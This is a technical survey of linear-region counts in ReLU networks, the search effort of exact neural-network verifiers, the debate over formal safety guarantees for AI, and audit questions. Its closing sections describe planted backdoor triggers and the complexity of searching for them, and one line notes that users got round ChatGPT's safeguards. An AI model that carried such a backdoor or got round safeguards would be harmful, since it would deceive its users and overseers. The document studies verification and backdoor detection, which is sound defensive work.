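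The number of pieces doubles at each layer only if every piece crosses 1/2. Suppose the output weights in all layers are 10% too small, so that the tent peaks at 0.9. The first four layers still produce 16 pieces, but two of these now run only between about 0.58 and 0.9. The fifth layer doesn't split those two, so the count is 30 instead of 32. Later layers leave more pieces unsplit, and after ten layers there are 628 instead of 1,024. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of Telgarsky's network, which severely reduced the number of pieces.

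Fragility alone does not show that ordinary networks have few regions, because the count in the 10% example still grows by a factor of about 1.8 per layer. Finding the typical count requires averaging over random weights.

### Why random weights add regions one neuron at a time

Hanin and Rolnick's argument is easiest to follow with one input. Write a neuron's pre-activation as s(x) − b, where b is a random threshold. A new region begins wherever s(x) crosses b. Over a short stretch dx, s moves by |s′(x)|dx, and the probability that b lies in the range it covers is this distance times the probability density ρ of b. The average number of crossings on an interval is therefore

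∫ E[ |s′(x)| · ρ(s(x)) ] dx.

If the average slope is at most C_grad and the density is at most C_bias, each neuron adds on average at most C_grad·C_bias breakpoints per unit length. For a network with N neurons,

average number of regions ≤ 1 + N · C_grad · C_bias · length.

The number of linear regions grows in proportion to N, and depth affects it only through the slopes. The sawtooth example does not contradict this result, because its slope at layer k is 2^k and its thresholds are placed exactly where they create the most regions.

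The theorem assumes that the weights have a joint probability density and that the biases have one conditional on the other parameters, which excludes exact coincidences among the parameters. Hanin and Rolnick's bound also assumes that the weights and biases are independent and that gradients are moderate. They show that standard initialisation keeps C_grad below C·exp(C·Σ1/n_j), where n_j is the width of hidden layer j and C is a constant that does not depend on the architecture. The sum is 0.1 for ten layers of 100 neurons and 2 for ten layers of five, so the guarantee is much stronger for wide networks than for deep, narrow ones.

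In their paper on activation patterns, published the same year, Hanin and Rolnick extended the result to d inputs. The theorem covers networks with one output and no shared weights. It requires the same kind of densities as before, and two limits that hold for every neuron or group of neurons:

- the average of the m-th power of the gradient's length is at most C_grad^m, for every m;
- the joint density of any k biases, given all the other parameters, is at most C_bias^k.

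For every cube whose side exceeds a certain minimum, the average number of activation regions that meet the cube, divided by the cube's volume, is then at most

(T·N)^d / d! if N ≥ d, and 2^N if N ≤ d.

The constant T depends only on C_grad and C_bias. Hanin and Rolnick also argue heuristically that the average total number of regions over the whole input space is at most about N^d/d!. When N is much larger than d, this is roughly the number for a single hidden layer with the same number of neurons.

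### Counts during training

The theorem can apply to networks after initialisation. But training might increase the gradients or the bias densities, and Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that nothing guarantees the constants stay bounded. They therefore counted regions during training.

In their first set of experiments, Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), reaching 95–98% test accuracy. They counted the regions along lines through the origin and a random training image. At the start of training, the number of regions was almost exactly the number of neurons, N. It fell a little early in training and then recovered. The average distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest region boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training.

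The two-dimensional counts of about N²/2 mentioned earlier come from a second set. For these, Hanin and Rolnick used the infinite plane through the origin and two training images, and averaged over five planes and ten training runs for each architecture. These counts also dipped slightly early in training, then rebounded. For three layers of 20 neurons, N²/2 is 1,800, while the number of conceivable patterns is 2^60, or about 10^18.

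Recognising digits is an easy task, so Hanin and Rolnick tried to increase the number of regions by making networks memorise noise. They replaced a fraction of the MNIST labels with random ones and trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons. The upper bound proved by Qi and colleagues would allow such a network 33^3 = 35,937 pieces along a line. The measured count stayed close to 96, the number of neurons, and rose only slightly as the share of random labels grew. They also trained the same architecture for 2,000 epochs to memorise random points in the plane, where the formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. More memorisation increased the number of regions by only a small constant factor, until the task became too hard and training failed. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights made little difference.

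In a newer study, Qi and colleagues found a change in the opposite direction. They trained small fully connected networks on random labels, made the task harder by adding points, and listed all the regions inside a bounded domain. With the architecture and training procedure fixed, harder tasks could sharply reduce the number of regions. In the most extreme cases, the networks also failed to form usable decision boundaries, which suggests that a low count may mean the network has not learned its task. Qi and colleagues restrict their claim to low-dimensional settings like theirs. Neither study found an exponential increase in the number of regions.

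The low count depends on the usual training procedure, since a designer can build in a high one. Milkert and colleagues (2025), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization and During Training*, restrict the weights so that training preserves the regions. The tent function shows how such a restriction can work. Instead of a fixed peak at 1/2, each layer has an adjustable peak position p, and the function rises as y/p up to p and then falls as (1 − y)/(1 − p). For every p strictly between 0 and 1, both sides of the tent cover the full range from 0 to 1, so n layers always produce 2^n pieces, wherever gradient descent moves the peaks within that interval.

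Hanin and Rolnick's theorem does not apply to this family, because a single number p determines all the weights and the bias of a layer, which therefore cannot have the joint density the theorem requires. The evidence for low region counts covers only networks with standard initialisation and training. An auditor who receives a network of unknown origin cannot assume that its region count is low.

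### Full counts with four and five inputs

Lines and planes cover very little of a high-dimensional input space. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) counted all the regions of some small trained networks. Their algorithm starts in one region and solves a linear program for each neuron to check whether that neuron's boundary forms one of the region's faces. It then crosses each face into the neighbouring region and repeats until it finds no new regions.

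The networks classify points from three random clusters. For hidden layers of 16 neurons, the table compares the average region counts with the exact count for a single hidden layer with the same total number of neurons and switching planes in general position.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Counted, 4 inputs | One-layer formula | Counted, 5 inputs | One-layer formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 269,000 | 242,825 |
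| 3 | 48 | 223,000 | 213,053 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million |
| 4 | 64 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million |

In five of the six cases the count is within about 11% of the formula, and in the sixth it is 39% lower. The result is good independent support for Hanin and Rolnick's heuristic, since it covers the whole input space of trained networks and was not part of their own experiments. The largest network has 2^64 possible patterns, or about 2 × 10^19. In the same table, however, going from four inputs to five multiplies the count by six to eight.

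Gaines and Bi also studied how the regions fit together, counting two regions as neighbours if they share a face. For almost all weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, whatever the network's width and depth.

A short argument proves this for two inputs. We can add the neurons one at a time, from the first layer to the last. If a new neuron's boundary consists of k segments, each segment cuts one existing region in two, so the network gains k regions. It also gains those k segments, plus at most k more because the boundary splits each old segment it crosses. The network therefore has at most twice as many segments as regions. Every segment borders two regions, so the average number of neighbours per region is at most four. For example, three lines in general position make seven regions and nine segments, which gives an average of 18/7, or about 2.6.

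Gaines and Bi prove an upper bound on the graph's diameter, which is the largest number of faces that the shortest route between any two regions must cross. The bound is of order m^ℓ, where m is the largest layer width and ℓ is the number of hidden layers, so it does not depend on the number of inputs. For the largest network in the table, which has five inputs, they estimate a diameter of about 71, and each region has 9.8 neighbours on average.

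A search that moves from region to region would thus find few exits from a typical region and short routes between regions. It would still have to identify which route leads to a counterexample. To prove that no counterexample exists, the search would have to visit every region in the input set, and a small diameter does not reduce the number of regions.

### The bound with 784 inputs

The bound (T·N)^d/d! is polynomial in the number of neurons but has the number of inputs in the exponent. For N = 1,000 neurons and T = 1, it gives:

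| Inputs, d | N^d/d! |
|---|---|
| 2 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 8 × 10^12 |
| 10 | 3 × 10^23 |
| 100 | 1 × 10^142 |
| 784 | about 10^421 |

A network with 1,000 neurons has at most 2^1000 activation patterns, or about 10^301. The bound exceeds this trivial limit from about 331 inputs upwards. For MNIST, which has 784 inputs, the bound is about 10^421, which exceeds the limit by a factor of about 10^120. The same formula gives the encouraging counts of around N²/2 when there are only two inputs.

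Looseness in the proof only partly explains the large value. By the exact formula, one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons in general position with 784 inputs has almost all of the 2^1000 possible patterns. If depth makes little difference on average, as Hanin and Rolnick argue, deeper networks with as many neurons and inputs should also have astronomically many regions. The "surprisingly few" patterns in their title are few compared with the exponential maximum for networks with a small number of inputs.

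Setting T to 1 also understates the theorem's bound. T grows with the peak density of the biases. In the experiments, the biases had a variance of 10^−6, which gives a peak density of about 400. The proof then multiplies the bound by 16 for each input. The region counts measured in planes fit T = 1 well, so the true average is probably much lower than the theorem guarantees, but the evidence for this comes from experiments with few dimensions.

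The bound on density also does not limit the number of regions in a small box around an image, because it applies only to cubes large enough for an average density to be meaningful. A box that allows each pixel to change by 0.1 in either direction has sides of 0.2 and a volume of 0.2^784, or about 10^−548. Multiplying this by 10^421 regions per unit volume would give about 10^−127 regions, but every box meets at least one.

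The geometric argument is strongest for controllers, which often have only a few inputs. Even for controllers, the number of regions can be small compared with 2^N and still be large. In the earlier example of 300 neurons and five inputs, a verifier that checked the regions one at a time would have to solve at least 2 × 10^10 linear programs.

### Why full counts stop at small networks

Counting regions directly is difficult partly because there can be too many to list. Gaines and Bi stopped listing the regions of a network with 128 neurons and eight inputs, trained on California house prices, after 8 million. The one-layer formula gives an estimated total of about 1.5 × 10^12, nearly 200,000 times as many. They also stopped at 8 million for a CIFAR-10 image classifier, even though they examined only two layers of 64 neurons that take a ten-dimensional internal representation as input. For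 MNIST they listed every region, but again only for the end of the network, three layers of eight neurons with five inputs.

Counting linear regions exactly is hard even for a program that doesn't list them. Stargalla and colleagues proved that the problem is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, for all six definitions of a linear region. The class #P contains the problems that ask how many certificates a question in NP has, such as how many assignments satisfy a formula, so a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as deciding whether any certificate exists.

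Their proof uses networks whose switching planes meet in special ways. Take

f = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x3) + max(0, x1 − x3).

Each of the three planes marks where two of the inputs are equal, so each region corresponds to one of the six rankings of the three inputs. Three planes in general position in three dimensions would make eight regions. The two missing patterns would require x1 > x2 > x3 > x1 or the reverse. For a larger graph with one neuron per edge, the number of regions equals the number of ways to direct the edges without creating a cycle, which is #P-hard to compute.

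For almost all weights, the planes are in general position, and the formula immediately gives the number of regions for one hidden layer. The hardness result for shallow networks therefore depends on exact coincidences, as do some of the hardness proofs for verification. That result does not explain why nobody has counted the regions of a typical trained network with several layers, where no such formula exists.

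With more layers, even much cruder questions are hard in the worst case. Stargalla and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one region, if regions are defined by the function the network computes. For three or more hidden layers, they built networks that have 2^n regions around each satisfying assignment of a formula with n variables, plus one region for everything else. Such a network has one region if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 2^n + 1 if it is satisfiable. Any method that estimated the count to within a factor smaller than 2^n + 1 would therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

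For verification, only the regions that meet the query's input set matter. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, describe a program that lists exactly these regions and also handles convolutional layers, pooling and residual connections. It splits regions layer by layer, as the algorithm of Froese and colleagues does, and uses linear programs to discard the neurons that cannot switch within a region. If m neurons remain, the number of pieces into which they cut the region is at most

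C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m neurons.

If there are no more remaining neurons than inputs, the sum is 2^m. This is usually the case for a small box around an image. The MNIST classifier has about 121 unstable neurons per query and 784 inputs, so the geometric limit would be 2^121 even if those neurons were all in one layer, the same bound as counting their activation patterns gives. The actual number of regions in such a box may be far smaller, but the theorems on random networks do not establish this, and a slice through the box shows only the regions it crosses.

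## How much of the possible work exact verifiers do

Theorems about linear regions put no useful limit on how many regions a small box around an image contains. The evidence that exact verifiers examine few cases therefore comes from counts that researchers recorded while running the verifiers. Some papers count how many times the verifier split a neuron, some count the nodes in an optimisation solver's search tree, and others count the boxes into which the verifier divided the input set.

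### Neuron splits in a collision-avoidance system

Katz and colleagues counted splits when they ran Reluplex on ACAS Xu, the prototype collision-avoidance system. Each of its 45 networks takes five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, which allows 2^300 patterns. They checked four properties on most of the networks and six others on a single network each. Five of the 171 queries timed out.

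Property 1 concerns a distant and much slower aircraft, for which the score of the advice "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, averaging about 37,000 splits and 2.7 hours per network. Properties 3 and 4 concern an aircraft directly ahead. Proofs of property 3 averaged about 1,240 splits and 11 minutes, and proofs of property 4 averaged about 570 splits and 5 minutes. The longest proof, of property 6 on one network, took 548,496 splits and 50 hours.

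The search for property 1 was also small for its depth. The longest chain of nested splits averaged 47. Splitting every case down to that depth would take 2^47 − 1 splits, or about 1.4 × 10^14, nearly four billion times as many as Reluplex made. Most branches must have ended much earlier. However, Katz and colleagues give only totals for each property, so the spread between networks is unknown, and the totals leave out the four networks that timed out on property 1.

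### Solver nodes for image classifiers

Tjeng and colleagues report medians and percentiles. Each query covers a small box around one test image, and they stopped the solver after 1,200 seconds. The CIFAR-10 networks have 3,072 inputs, while the MNIST networks have 784.

The MNIST classifier with about 121 unstable neurons per query was trained to keep an upper bound on its worst-case error low. For more than 95% of the images, the solver explored no nodes. The 99th percentile was one node, the maximum was 1,387, and every run finished.

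The results varied more for a second network with the same architecture, which Tjeng and colleagues trained on adversarial examples (images altered to fool the network). The median number of nodes was again zero, but one image in twenty needed more than 3,500, and about 3% of the runs timed out. For a third MNIST classifier, with one layer of 500 neurons, the median was 39 nodes and 16% of the runs timed out. Its 90th percentile, 17,608 nodes, probably reflects how many nodes the solver could process in 20 minutes more than how many the queries required.

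The node count also excludes most of the computation. On the first classifier, an average query took 3.52 seconds, of which the verifier spent 3.44 seconds computing bounds on the neurons and 0.08 seconds searching. To compute the bounds, it starts with fast interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs for neurons in later layers that are still undecided, so a query with zero nodes can involve many linear programs.

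### Input boxes in recent verifiers

Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu in a mode that splits the input set into boxes rather than splitting neurons. Without their new method, clipping, the verifier proved 138 properties and processed about 7.2 million boxes, or 52,000 per proved property. It took only about two seconds per property on a graphics processor.

Clipping reuses linear constraints that the verifier has already computed. The version that needs less computation uses them to trim parts of each box that no longer need checking. The stronger version, complete clipping, uses them to tighten the bounds on individual neurons. With complete clipping, the verifier proved 139 properties using about 1.5 million boxes.

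The number of boxes can also be very high. Zhou and colleagues verified that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable over a wide range of states. With complete clipping, the proof took 1.1 billion boxes and 22 hours. With the version of clipping that takes less computation per box, it took 2.6 billion boxes and 58 hours. Without clipping, the verifier did not finish within three days.

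In the table, the U in 2^U is the average number of unstable neurons per query. A dash means the count does not apply or there is no figure to compare. "MIP" refers to the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues.

| Verifier and queries | 2^N | 2^U | Neuron splits (mean) | Solver nodes (median / mean / maximum) | Input boxes (mean) | Mean time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
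| Reluplex, property 1, 41 proved | 2^300 | – | 37,131 | – | – | 2.7 h | 4 of 45 |
| Reluplex, property 2, 1 proved | 2^300 | – | 88,388 | – | – | 7.7 min | none |
| Reluplex, property 2, 35 refuted | 2^300 | – | 8,129 | – | – | 39 min | none |
| Reluplex, property 3, 42 proved | 2^300 | – | 1,240 | – | – | 11 min | none |
| Reluplex, property 4, 42 proved | 2^300 | – | 570 | – | – | 5 min | none |
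| MIP, MNIST, trained with a bound | 2^4804 | 2^121 | – | 0 / 1.9 / 1,387 | – | 3.5 s | none |
| MIP, MNIST, trained on adversarial examples | 2^4804 | 2^546 | – | 0 / 750 / 50,360 | – | 136 s | 3.0% |
| MIP, MNIST, one hidden layer | 2^500 | 2^298 | – | 39 / 4,641 / 29,887 | – | 312 s | 16.5% |
| MIP, CIFAR-10, residual network | 2^107496 | 2^1906 | – | 0 / 41 / 5,022 | – | 15 s | 0.3% |
| α,β-CROWN, ACAS Xu, 138 proved | 2^300 | – | – | – | 51,843 | 2.0 s | – |
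| The same with complete clipping, 139 proved | 2^300 | – | – | – | 11,029 | 1.2 s | – |

A neuron split creates two cases, so a search with 37,000 splits has up to about 74,000 nodes. Box counts can't be converted this way, because one box can contain parts of many regions and one region can extend over many boxes.

### Why the search stays small

Much of the reduction comes before the search starts, when the bounds show that many neurons are stable. In the CIFAR-10 residual network, fewer than 2% of the 107,496 ReLUs were unstable on an average query.

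Tjeng and colleagues tested how much this matters by weakening the bounds for the first MNIST classifier, using the same network and images throughout. When they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of just the small box, the mean number of nodes rose from 1.9 to 650, the median rose from 0 to 65, and about 0.5% of the runs timed out. When they kept the box but made each neuron's bounds symmetric around zero, which loosens the relaxation, the mean was 1,279 nodes and 3% of the runs timed out.

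Bounds on the outputs help too. If the highest possible score of one label is below the lowest possible score of another, the first label can never have the top score, so the verifier can ignore it. This removed between six and seven of the ten labels on average on the same classifier, but none on the one-layer network.

During the search, each relaxation bound can rule out many patterns at once. If a query has U unstable neurons and the verifier closes a node after fixing k of them, it skips all the patterns below that node, of which there are up to 2^(U − k). With 121 unstable neurons, closing the root rules out all 2^121 patterns, and closing a node after ten splits rules out up to 2^111. Most of the patterns that the verifier avoids checking are therefore ruled out by closing nodes near the root.

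This makes the first few splits especially important. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, propose spending more time choosing them. Before committing to a split, the verifier provisionally splits each neuron on a short list of candidates to a depth of two and compares the results. After the first five levels or rounds, it returns to a faster rule.

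The paper reports solving times and numbers of solved queries, but not node counts. For α,β-CROWN, lookahead made the proofs that needed branching 15 to 24% faster on average, depending on the benchmark. In Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, it reduced the time for one hard query from 538 to 66 seconds. It increased the time for an easy query from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, because choosing the splits took longer than solving the query had taken without lookahead. Lookahead did not change the query or the network's regions, so the time saved on the hard query came from the search.

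Many patterns never come up because they contradict themselves. Zhou and colleagues give a small network whose two neurons have the pre-activations

z1 = x1 − 7x2 + 6 and z2 = 5x1 − x2 − 7,

with x1 between −1 and 2 and x2 between −2 and 1. Over this box, z1 ranges from −2 to 22 and z2 from −13 to 5, so both neurons are unstable and there are four possible patterns. Now suppose the verifier fixes the first neuron off, which means that x1 − 7x2 + 6 ≤ 0. Since x2 is at most 1, x1 can be at most 1. Since x1 is at least −1, x2 must be at least 5/7. On this smaller box, z2 is at most 5 − 5/7 − 7, or about −2.7, so the second neuron must be off as well. The verifier never creates the case "first off, second on".

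In a deep network, one split can fix many other neurons in this way, which helps explain why Katz and colleagues often needed to split only about 10% of the ReLUs. For ACAS Xu, 10% is 30 neurons, which gives at most 2^30, or about a billion, cases. The average search for property 1 was much smaller, since the verifier rules out many branches before it has split that many neurons.

When Reluplex undoes several splits after a contradiction, it also skips the untried half of each split. In an example from Katz and colleagues, a contradiction appears after the eighth nested split but results from the fifth, so Reluplex undoes splits 8, 7 and 6 at once.

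### Proved and refuted queries

To prove a property, a verifier must rule out counterexamples in every branch, but it can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample. For the false query on the unit square, it found one at the first node.

Li and colleagues designed E-Globe to find counterexamples early. At each node, it searches for a low output under constraints that represent every ReLU exactly, so any solution gives a real input and the network's actual output for it. If that output is negative, the verifier stops with a counterexample. The search is local and can miss the lowest output, so E-Globe still needs lower bounds from a relaxation to prove a property.

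A pooled average of proved and refuted queries could therefore make proofs seem to require less work than they do. Katz and colleagues list the two outcomes separately, but their results don't show a consistent difference. For property 2, the 35 refuted queries averaged about 8,100 splits and the only proof took 88,388, but the proof finished in under eight minutes, while the refutations averaged 39 minutes. Refuting property 8 took Reluplex 11 hours and 116,697 splits, more splits than it needed to prove property 5 or property 10.

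One reason may be the search order. According to *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), Reluplex does not appear to prioritize any branch, so it may reach the branch with the counterexample late.

Katz and colleagues also tried eight simple queries on two ACAS Xu networks, each of which had a solution. Reluplex found a solution to each in 2 to 93 seconds. The general-purpose solver Gurobi answered three in about a second without splitting any cases but failed to answer the other five within four hours, so a query can be hard even when a counterexample exists.

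Tjeng and colleagues report node counts for proofs and counterexamples together, but counterexamples can't account for the low counts on their first MNIST classifier. The verifier refuted 4.38% of the queries, including those where the network misclassified the original image. It explored no nodes for more than 95% of queries, so it must have proved more than 90% of all queries without branching.

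The same calculation is less informative when the allowed change is larger. For a network with the same architecture and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), the verifier refuted 49% of the queries, and in over half of these the original image was already a counterexample. The median was one node, but this is weak evidence of how much work a proof takes.

Davis and colleagues count separately the proofs that needed branching. On six image benchmarks, α,β-CROWN with lookahead solved 619 queries. It proved 413 of them by branch and bound and settled the other third before branching, either by finding a counterexample with an attack or by using a relaxation alone.

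The remaining 453 of the 1,072 queries do not give a reliable timeout rate. Davis and colleagues say their totals include both proved and refuted queries, but Zhou and colleagues report nearly the same numbers for proofs alone on benchmarks with the same names. Some of the 453 may therefore have known counterexamples.

### Verifiers that enumerate every region

The verifiers described so far prune cases, dropping each one as soon as a bound settles it. Other exact verifiers compute every output the network can produce on the input set before checking the property. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes one that splits the input set into polyhedra layer by layer, much as the region-listing algorithm of Froese and colleagues does. Later versions use star sets, which describe each piece by a centre, a list of directions and linear limits on how far the piece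 extends along them.

If the verifier discards empty pieces, it ends with one piece for each activation region that meets the input set. The number of pieces depends only on the network and the input set, not on the property's threshold. In the unit square example, such a verifier would always produce four pieces, whereas branch and bound needed one node or five. Counts from complete enumeration therefore measure the network's geometry, unlike counts from a pruning search.

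*NNV* (2020) compares the two approaches on ACAS Xu. The exact star-set method checked property 3 on all 45 networks in 1,371 seconds and property 4 in 470 seconds, using four processor cores. It proved each property for 42 networks and refuted it for three, with no timeouts.

These times imply that the input sets contain far fewer regions than the 2 × 10^10 or so that the one-layer formula gives for the whole input space. The verifier took an average of 30 seconds per network for property 3. Even at a million regions per second, far faster than such a program could run, it would have processed only 30 million regions, less than 0.2% of the 2 × 10^10.

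The approximate version of the method replaces all the pieces with a single star set that contains every possible output. It proved property 3 for 29 networks in a total of 52 seconds and property 4 for 32 networks in 19 seconds, so one set was enough for 61 of the 84 true queries. A pruning verifier that started with this set would record one case for each of those 61 queries, however many regions the input set contains.

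In the same comparison, the exact star-set method was also about 25 times faster than Reluplex on property 4. When an input set contains few regions, listing them all can be quicker than running a more complicated search that avoids most of them.

Enumeration does worse when the input set is large. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) presents another method that computes the exact outputs before checking the property. On property 1 it was slower than ReluVal, a verifier that bounds the output and splits the input set in two where necessary. The paper attributes this to property 1's wide input range, which contains many linear regions. The method must process all of them, even where a simple bound would prove the property.

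Other verifiers also work through the regions. The verifier in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023) computes the whole reachable set of an ACAS Xu network, then checks that it lies in the safe zone. Each experiment had a limit of 48 hours. The verifier in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) moves from region to region and solves a set of linear programs in each. If it covers the whole input set, the number of regions it visits is the number of geometric regions in that set.

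The tool nnenum combines enumeration with pruning. It uses star sets and, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), works at several levels of abstraction while remaining exact. When an over-approximation settles a case, nnenum does not have to divide it further. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* reports that nnenum took under ten minutes for all the ACAS Xu benchmarks on a standard laptop. Reluplex had taken about 110 hours for the proofs of property 1 alone. Because of the abstraction, one path in nnenum's search can cover many regions, so the number of paths no longer gives the number of regions.

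Clipping can greatly change a pruning count without changing the geometry. On lsnc, a benchmark of neural controllers, α,β-CROWN proved 40 properties using 142 million boxes. With complete clipping, it proved the same number using 5.3 million, the 96% reduction mentioned earlier.

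## Whether exact verification could audit a large model

The node and box counts so far come from small controllers and image classifiers. Auditing a large language model in the same way would require a verifier that can handle the model and a question precise enough for the verifier to check. Advocates and critics of formal guarantees for advanced AI have argued about both requirements.

### The case for formal guarantees

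Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of safety-critical AI should have to supply quantitative guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Tests can find failures but can't show that none remain. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

The guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues propose has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in that model. They grade this evidence from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). Ordinary testing reaches level 5 at most. They want at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of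 the state space it has not yet covered. A proof from an exact verifier would reach level 9, though only for the property in the query. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on Reluplex.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). They don't regard exponential worst-case cost as a decisive obstacle. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but solvers for logical formulas do well on practical problems, and programs already search the enormous game trees of chess and Go. Dividing a proof into parts also helps. If a search for a proof of length 2n takes 2^(2n) steps, two searches for halves of length n take 2^n + 2^n. For n = 50, that is about 2 × 10^15 steps instead of 10^30.

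Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that the proofs must exist. A computer has a finite number of states, so any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a capable adversary may find out how. But this argument leaves out the length of the proof. Verification is coNP-complete, so if every true property of a ReLU network had a proof of polynomial length, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers think is false. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that a simple program can check a proof in time proportional to its length, but the proof may be enormous. For the quadrotor controller of Zhou and colleagues, the proof was in effect a list of 1.1 billion boxes.

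Neither group relies on exact verification of a large network. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful verified systems will "generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy". They would use neural networks to discover algorithms, then rewrite these as ordinary code and prove the code correct. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest simplified models of a network, separate proofs for the components of a system, and training methods that take verification into account. In their design, a checker must approve each output before that output can affect the world. The amount of computation this check needs depends on the output and the world model, not directly on the number of parameters in the AI system.

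### The critics and a reply

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes the most direct objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far larger than anything formal tools can usefully verify. He adds that proofs about real numbers are irrelevant to a model that uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at each step. He supports formal verification as one method among several and objects mainly to exaggerated claims for it.

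The number of parameters alone doesn't determine whether exact verification is feasible, since most ReLUs in a large network can be stable on a given query, as in the CIFAR-10 residual network of Tjeng and colleagues. Rounding errors are a real problem, but verifiers can account for them. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, computes bounds that remain valid under floating-point arithmetic.

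Andrew Dickson raises a different problem in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which is that proofs apply to symbols while safety concerns the physical world. For example, the formal tool that engineers used on the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software guaranteed that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the landing would succeed. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions. Dickson also doubts that anyone could build a world model for a chatbot, since its developers can't know who will read an answer or what that reader will do with it.

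Similar doubts predate today's language models. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought long-term safety could be proved only for a fictitious AGI that needs an infeasible amount of computation.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 paper, argues that a world model does not have to be precise as long as it errs on the safe side. It might claim only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, without predicting the temperature. To show that a virus cannot infect people, the co-author would check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This is much simpler than simulating a whole body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies. A relaxation errs on the safe side in the same way.

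But the co-author largely agrees with Dickson about chatbots. Natural language is such an open domain that formally specifying safety "seems intractable", and the method is better suited to power grids and supply chains. Neither side therefore claims that a verifier could certify a chatbot as safe in general, and an audit would have to check narrower properties.

### Local, global and trigger questions

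A query about a small box around one image is called local. An audit made up of local queries covers only the boxes it checks, whereas a global property must hold for every input in the network's domain.

Wurm (2026) classifies several global properties in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. Monotonicity requires, for example, that a credit-risk score never fall when a risk factor rises. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing a protected attribute not change the classification. Non-interference requires that a secret part of the input not affect the output. All of these properties compare two inputs, so the query contains two copies of the network. For non-interference, the copies share the public inputs but have separate secret inputs, and the verifier searches for a case where their outputs differ.

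An auditor may also want to check for a planted backdoor. A backdoored network behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixels, which forces it to output a particular class. The auditor would need to determine whether there is a patch that forces this class on every input containing it.

| Audit question | Logical form | Worst-case class for ReLU networks |
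|---|---|---|
| Does the label stay the same near this image? | for every input in a box | coNP-complete |
| Is the network monotone, fair or free of interference? | for every pair of inputs | coNP-complete |
| Does a trigger exist? | there is a patch such that, for every input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can a small change alter the class of any input? | for every input, there is a change | in Π₂ᵖ; hardness open |

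Two questions in the same complexity class can still typically require very different amounts of computation. A query about a pair of inputs has twice as many neurons as a query about one input, and fewer of them are stable because the input set is the whole domain. Tjeng and colleagues found that using bounds computed over all possible images greatly increased the number of search nodes, even though the queries concerned small boxes.

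The global properties that are easiest to state may also be too strict. Wurm notes that if the secret correlates with anything in the training data, a trained network will fail exact non-interference, though usually by an amount too small to matter. Practitioners want to know whether the output depends appreciably on the secret, and he places that question one level higher, alongside the trigger question.

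### Why a trigger search is harder than verification

The class Σ₂ᵖ resembles NP, except that checking the certificate for a yes answer may itself be a coNP question. Π₂ᵖ is the same class with yes and no swapped. The trigger question belongs to Σ₂ᵖ if each entry of the patch can take only finitely many values, such as 256 brightness levels per pixel. The patch is the certificate, and an ordinary verification query checks it.

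To prove that the question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, Wurm starts from a formula with m clauses and two groups of variables, u and v. The problem is to decide whether some setting of u makes the formula false for every setting of v. He builds a network whose output M is the number of true clauses when all inputs are 0 or 1. Fractional inputs never give a higher M than the 0s and 1s they round to. The patch covers the u inputs, and each of its pixels can be only 0 or 1. The network assigns the input to the target class exactly when M is below m − 1/2, so a trigger is a setting of u that leaves at least one clause false for every setting of v.

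For the clauses "u or v" and "u or not v", m is 2, so the network outputs the target class when M is below 1.5. If the patch sets u to 0, at most one clause can be true, so M is at most 1, every input gets the target class, and the patch is a trigger. If the patch sets u to 1, both clauses are true and M is 2, so the patch is not a trigger. The answer is obvious with two variables, but with many, checking each candidate patch is itself a hard verification problem.

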